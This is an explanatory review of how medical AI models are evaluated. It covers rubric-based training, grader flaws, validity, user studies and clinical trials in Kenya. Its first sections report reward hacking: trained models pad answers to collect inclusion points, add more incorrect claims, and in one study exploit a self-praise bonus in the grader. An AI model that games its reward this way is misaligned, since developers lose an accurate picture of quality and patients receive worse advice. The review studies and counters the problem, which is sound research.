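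### Why training on a rubric can make answers worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics reward adding material much more than they penalise mistakes. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the facts an answer needs but not every false statement it might contain.

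Suppose a rubric gives nine points for including certain facts and one for making no false statements. A model loses one point for its first false statement and nothing for any others. Once it has made one, adding more material can raise its score but can't lower it.

The trained model's behavior fits this explanation. By weight, it met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its result on the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

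This evidence is correlational. Training changed the model in many ways at once, and the researchers did not train another model on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed accurate and concise.

Later experiments that changed the reward suggest that the imbalance in weights is only part of the problem. When Ryu and colleagues increased the weight of criteria about faults, the trained model's win rate against the original model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5% on medical questions and fell slightly on HealthBench.

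*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up rubric points, which lets easy points make up for a missing decision. To test this, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the 0.9- and 0.3-point changes are no larger than noise. Any developer can run this check before spending money on training.

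After training, the model scored higher on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases (32.1, up from 26.6) but much lower on its consensus criteria (26.0, down from 54.1). The consensus criteria cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. When the researchers kept the wording of every training criterion but gave credit only if all the criteria in a group were met, the consensus score after training was 34.9. Missing criteria therefore can't explain the whole decline, though most of it remained after this change.

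### Do criteria written by experts prevent this?

Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria in that experiment, yet the same training improved results on one set and worsened them on the other. A higher score therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, even when experts write the criteria.

HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced than the machine-generated ones, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoiding faults. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, the reversal was weaker. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. But the trained model had still learned from machine-generated rubrics, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model trains on physicians' criteria.

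Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained a model on physicians' criteria from HealthBench. With either of two graders, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of stronger models fell. They also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one case, a grader gave credit for asking where a patient lived when the answer only mentioned that guidelines vary by region. A weak grader can therefore undermine even a rubric written by physicians.

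One flaw in a grader can make training lower a model's performance. In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on HealthBench with and without a bonus for answers that praised themselves. Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. They tried four such bonuses on each of two datasets, and in two of the eight runs the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

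Experts' work on the criteria helps. Training on the physician-edited rubrics described in the first section worked better than training on the machine drafts, and Lyu and colleagues found some of the largest gains on HealthBench.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rubric training can satisfy experts. The researchers trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations, using a rubric partly based on established scales for assessing doctors. The model could earn up to 3 points for the quality of a consultation. It lost 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for a contraindicated action (one unsafe for that patient), which was enough to cancel a perfect quality score. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. The researchers did not train a version without the penalties, so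 the penalties may not be why the model did well. The grader also had the correct diagnosis for each training case, which graders of ordinary medical questions often lack.

Mahmoud and colleagues' first finding, about grader errors, therefore applies well to criteria written by experts, but their second applies less clearly. Physicians' rubrics can also reward long answers that contain mistakes, but none of these studies found a reversal as large as 78.4% after training on physicians' criteria with a strong grader.

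### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. The results below come from different tests, so they show how much each remedy improved on an ordinary rubric reward, but not which is best.

| Remedy | Result measured | Ordinary rubric reward | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reward | Win rate against the original model on medical questions | 3.1% | 68.0% |
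| Protocol-level rubric | Score on physicians' consensus criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| No credit for missing content | Accuracy on medical research questions, three models | 51.6–72.4% | 72.0–78.4% |
| Dropping criteria at random | HealthBench-Hard score late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% |

Ryu and colleagues' precision reward makes unnecessary text costly. A grader divides an answer into sentences and checks whether each is correct and necessary. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both checks, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward combines them:

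reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, of which eight pass, and earns 70% of the rubric's points. Its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.7 / 1.1 = 0.51. A ten-sentence answer with seven passing sentences and 60% of the points gets 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.65. An ordinary rubric reward would be higher for the longer answer.

The precision reward cut the average answer from 9,195 characters to 3,533, while the rubric score fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, one for necessity and one for correctness, gave a win rate of just 4.3%. The 68.0% win rate is partly due to the judges' instructions, which emphasised the same qualities as the reward, but the model also won 84.8% of comparisons under the second set of instructions. The reward still relies on a language model to recognise false statements, which is difficult in specialist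 fields.

The protocol-level rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combine the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Training on these rubrics improved both HealthBench scores compared with ordinary rubric training, but the consensus score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so a developer who cares most about the consensus criteria would do better not to train on them. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall rating worked about as well, with a score of 36.7. Limiting answer length hardly helped.

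Fan and Yoon's method scores an answer three times on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and has supporting evidence. The lowest score determines the credit for the criterion, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 earn 0.2. The method also revises the criteria during training and adds a separate reward for including important facts. It raised accuracy on research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with the standard training algorithm, but it beat the best of three other algorithms without these changes by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences that small could be due to chance.

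In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed 30% to 50% of the criteria at random at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Dropping about half the criteria gave a score of 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard late in training. The ordinary run had peaked at 31.2% around step 240, so stopping it then would have worked slightly better. But the training grader's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising, to 72%.

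Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without a panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the criteria reward. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The same experiment shows how much a rubric score depends on whether the model can see the criteria. In medicine, the untrained model earned about 75% of the points when it could see them and only 25% when it couldn't. Throughout training, the model's score without the criteria stayed well below 75%.

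### What to keep out of training

A rubric score remains evidence of quality only if the developer keeps the test's criteria and grader out of training, along with the test questions and the experts who judge the final answers.

Testing with new questions and a new panel may not be enough if the test criteria resemble the training criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues did both, but their rubrics came from the same collection as the training rubrics, and judges who used them still preferred the trained model. The decline appeared only when the judges stopped using the rubrics. A developer therefore also needs a test with different criteria, such as questions with known answers, or experts who compare answers without seeing the rubric.

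Liévin and colleagues say that scores from the training rubric mainly show that the model learned to optimise its reward, and they treat outside tests as their main evidence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both the training consultations and one of those tests, so the blind comparison by clinicians is stronger evidence.

The final test must also not be used to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. If a developer tries 20 versions and keeps the one that the panel scores highest, some of its lead will be luck, and the panel's score will be too high. The developer should use one set of questions and judges to choose the version, and a different set to produce the reported results.

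HealthBench's conversations and criteria are public, and Fan and Yoon trained on all but the hardest part, which they kept for testing. A developer who reports a HealthBench score should therefore say whether any of this material was used in training, including to write new questions or rubrics.

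## Do good scores mean the model serves its purpose in practice?

If a developer keeps the test questions, criteria and judges out of training, the score is a fair measure of how well the model does on the test. It doesn't show whether the model helps patients recover or helps clients get sound advice at a price they can afford, which is harder to determine.

### Why a domain's purpose is hard to measure

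Outcomes often come late. A badly drafted clause may matter only when the parties have a dispute five years later, and by then the developer has replaced the model that drafted it. Outcomes also have many causes. Most patients with a sore throat recover whatever the doctor prescribes, and a client can lose a case that the lawyer argued well.

The people involved also want different things. Suppose a law firm that charges fixed fees uses a model to draft settlement letters. The firm saves four hours per case, but its clients receive 3% less in settlements on average. A single combined score would hide both the firm's gain and the clients' loss. Someone has to decide before the test whose interests come first, or the developer can report whichever result improved.

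### Construct validity and its parts

Whether a model serves its purpose is hard to measure, so most tests measure something easier. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity into several parts, including the four in this table. The table's medical and legal examples are invented.

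| Part | What to check | Medical test | Legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Whether the test covers every important aspect of the ability | An exam about diagnosis leaves out follow-up and referral | Questions about case law leave out deadlines and what the client wants |
| Convergent validity | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models with high exam scores should also write better treatment plans | Models with high bar exam scores should also write better memos |
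| Predictive validity | Whether scores forecast later performance | Higher-scoring models should lead to fewer errors in the clinic | Higher-scoring models should produce fewer drafts that a partner has to redo |
| Ecological validity | Whether the test resembles real use | Real patients mention symptoms in no particular order and forget some | Real clients bring a pile of documents and half the story |

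Convergent validity is the easiest to check, and the results are not reassuring. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) compared a commercial system, Doctorina, with eight physicians and four general models on 150 simulated consultations. Getting the main diagnosis right correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.29) with physicians' ratings of the proposed tests and treatment. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right diagnosis but was rated below "good" for its tests or its treatment. In 14 cases, it got the diagnosis wrong but both ratings were good or excellent. The correlations are low partly because most of the better systems' ratings were at the top of the scale, which left little variation to explain. Even so, a test of diagnosis alone would be a poor guide to the rest of the consultation.

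The conflict is sharper in *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates a psychiatric hospital. Human experts averaged 37 percentage points more than the strongest medical model on objective measures of competence. But assessors who rated the consultations gave the best language models higher marks than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96). A hospital could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the models outperform experts, depending on which results it used.

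Few test makers closely examine whether good scores mean a model serves its purpose. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted a mere suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa-like measure averaged 0.52). GDPval, which uses professionals' own work, came out after the period reviewed.

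In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure statistically whether benchmarks test the abilities they are meant to test. If ten benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and a single hidden ability should explain most of the pattern. Psychologists use factor analysis to find such abilities in people's test results. It works badly on language models because larger models do better at almost everything, so the "ability" it finds is mostly the model's size. Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from size or from other scores, but it does not account for errors in the benchmarks themselves.

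Kearns combined the two, so that model size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and each score also contains some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined version fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on left-out benchmarks better than the rival method. This is useful evidence of convergent validity. But if every benchmark gives the model all the relevant facts at once, the hidden abilities will include that advantage, and comparing benchmarks will not reveal it.

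### What happens when the public uses a model

In a randomised experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people had to supply the facts themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as if they had the symptoms at home. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

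The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
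| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and somewhat under half of its answers included one.

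The average falls by about 26 percentage points between the first and second rows of the table, largely because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The average falls by at least another 34 points between the second and third rows, although the model had already mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

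The larger loss therefore came after the model had given the right information, so more medical knowledge would do little to prevent it. Ranking the possibilities clearly, or stating plainly which one needs urgent attention, might help more.

The experiment also tested whether other scores predicted how well people did with a model's help. The researchers picked 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients, played by language models, weren't much better at predicting participants' results. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people chose the right course of action only 2 to 3 points more often, and there was no relationship between simulated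 and real scores for naming conditions.

The participants were acting and had no real symptoms to worry about. Developers have also since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Later work places part of the problem even earlier, before a patient knows what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors solve this by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Most tests give the model that history ready-made. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". A long answer covering every possibility would probably earn many rubric points, but the best reply may be a question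 about warning signs, because the user may only have skipped a meal, or may have weakness on one side of the body and need an ambulance.

Other people's opinions can also distort the information the model receives. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health, in the dispute described in the first section, found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6), but even an effect at the lower end would matter to patients whose friends or relatives play down their symptoms.

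There is less evidence from outside medicine, but it is more encouraging. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Poor results are therefore not inevitable when lay people use a model, though these novices had much more time with the models than the participants in the medical experiment, and the models were newer. The models also often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The study tested answers to set tasks, so it doesn't show what happens in a laboratory or a business.

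### Approval, errors and recovery in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, because researchers there measured clinicians' opinions, their errors and their patients' recovery with nearly the same tool. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for about four years and are not physicians. A program called AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice. GPT-4o had written instructions but no extra training for the clinics, so the results concern language models in general and don't show what expert training adds.

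*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits during the first rollout, in which Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then reported a formal trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The trial's main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

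| Measure | Rollout study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' approval | All who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial | Studied separately |
| Errors and quality of care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients' recovery | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | 2.2% treatment failure with the tool, 2.0% without |

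The effect shrinks with each row. Clinicians were unanimous, the physicians saw a moderate improvement, and neither difference in patients' recovery was statistically significant.

The gap between the second and third rows has several possible causes. The rollout study reports one avoided treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the physicians found such errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet among patients of clinicians without the tool who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within about a week. The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the errors it prevented may have been missing notes rather than mistakes in treatment.

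OpenAI funded the rollout study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians' ratings were blind, which limits the scope for bias. An automated grader would have made the tool look better, since GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

In the trial, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients,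 so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

Failures were too rare for the trial to be conclusive. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 21,600 patients, even if their outcomes were all independent. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and the researchers cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

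The trial also didn't measure some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits the tool with prompting a diagnosis in a child who would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication, and the child may need surgery. A missed diagnosis might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days, so the story doesn't contradict the trial. But one case can't show how often the tool helps, or how often a clinician would have found the problem anyway.

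The trial's results differed for patients and for whoever pays for the drugs. Patients were equally satisfied with and without the tool, at a median of 4 out of 5. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient, so the payer may save money, before counting the cost of building and supporting the software. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is accurate, but the improvement in decisions was a secondary result.

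Good advice also has to be followed to help. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed another 57.3%. As in the experiment with the public, much of the model's knowledge didn't affect the final decision.

Many deployments produce evidence only for the first row of the table. At the Mayo Clinic, The Daily Dose emails radiation oncology staff a summary of each day's patients. Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (*The Daily Dose*, 2026) surveyed its users after a month, and 55 of 110 replied. Most respondents read the summaries at least a few times a week, 49% were satisfied with the system's performance and 31% were not. About 27% thought it saved them at least ten minutes a day, while 22% thought it saved no time. Some wrote that summaries were wrong or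 left out critical information, but a survey can't show how often that happened or whether it affected a patient.

### When a score chooses the product

Developers usually have several versions of a system before they release one to clinics or law firms, and they often use an automated grader to choose between them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a grader used this way is part of the product. Their example is a system that writes up medical visits and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note passes if the grader's rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions.

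A missing instruction in one note can become a recurring error if the team chooses prompts by score. Suppose the team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If that prompt produces concise notes that tend to leave out such instructions, the omissions the grader misses will recur across patients. The result is much the same as when the model is trained on the grader's scores, as described in the previous section.

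Adding a criterion may not be enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment that tested eight grader designs. The graders were good at spotting added or altered content, but they did little better than chance at distinguishing complete notes from notes with a fact removed. The grader's instructions also affect the results, so writing them is a decision about the product. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

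The remedy, as with training, is to keep the final test separate from the choice of version. Abou Mrad and colleagues would compare the chosen version with the one it would replace, using assessors who don't know which version wrote each answer or how the grader scored it.

### From exam to trial

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence as a series of tiers, from benchmarks to silent use on live cases to randomised trials. Experience at Penda and with the British public suggests two more tiers, tests with real users and supervised use. Each tier costs more than the one before and catches problems that the earlier ones can't.

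An exam comes first because it takes little effort to run. A developer can use it to rule out models that lack the necessary knowledge and to compare many candidates in a day.

Next, real users try the model on invented cases, where a mistake hurts nobody. This shows whether people supply the right facts and act on the answer. Such a test can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. A law firm could have people read about an invented landlord dispute and then ask the model what to do.

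In silent use, the model runs on live cases, but the people handling them don't see its output. The developer learns how well it handles incomplete records, unusual cases and the ordinary mix of work. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, which showed how often they left a problem uncorrected that would have triggered a red warning. Silent use can't show whether people would act on the model's output.

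Supervised use can show whether a model with good scores serves its purpose in practice. Professionals see the output, keep the final decision and report problems. At Penda, the tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once. Earlier testing had missed this, and engineers had to rebuild part of the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who couldn't. That changed only after managers began coaching them and sharing individual results. The rollout study therefore measured the tool together with the coaching, and a clinic that installed only the software might see less benefit.

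Small audits at this stage can be falsely reassuring. Penda's staff reviewed 99 responses from an earlier version and found none that were harmful, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. In the later trial, experts rated 4.2% of the 1,000 red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The 4.2% covers only the most serious warnings from a newer version, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

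A randomised trial also estimates what would have happened without the model. It usually has to assign professionals instead of individual patients or clients, because a clinician who has learned something from the tool still knows it when treating the next patient without it. McKinney and colleagues describe why the outcome is hard to choose. The quality of a note is easy to attribute to the model but means little by itself. Survival matters much more, but many other things affect it. Measuring both, as in Kenya, at least shows whether better notes are accompanied by better survival.

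Not every change needs a trial. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blind comparison and a monitored release for a small, low-risk change. They would require a test in the intended setting for a change that is risky, affects many patients and is hard to reverse. Trials are also slow. The one in Kenya tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results came out in summer 2026, when much stronger models were available. A developer can repeat the exam, the user test and the silent run for every new version, and run another trial only when a change is big enough to make the old result irrelevant.
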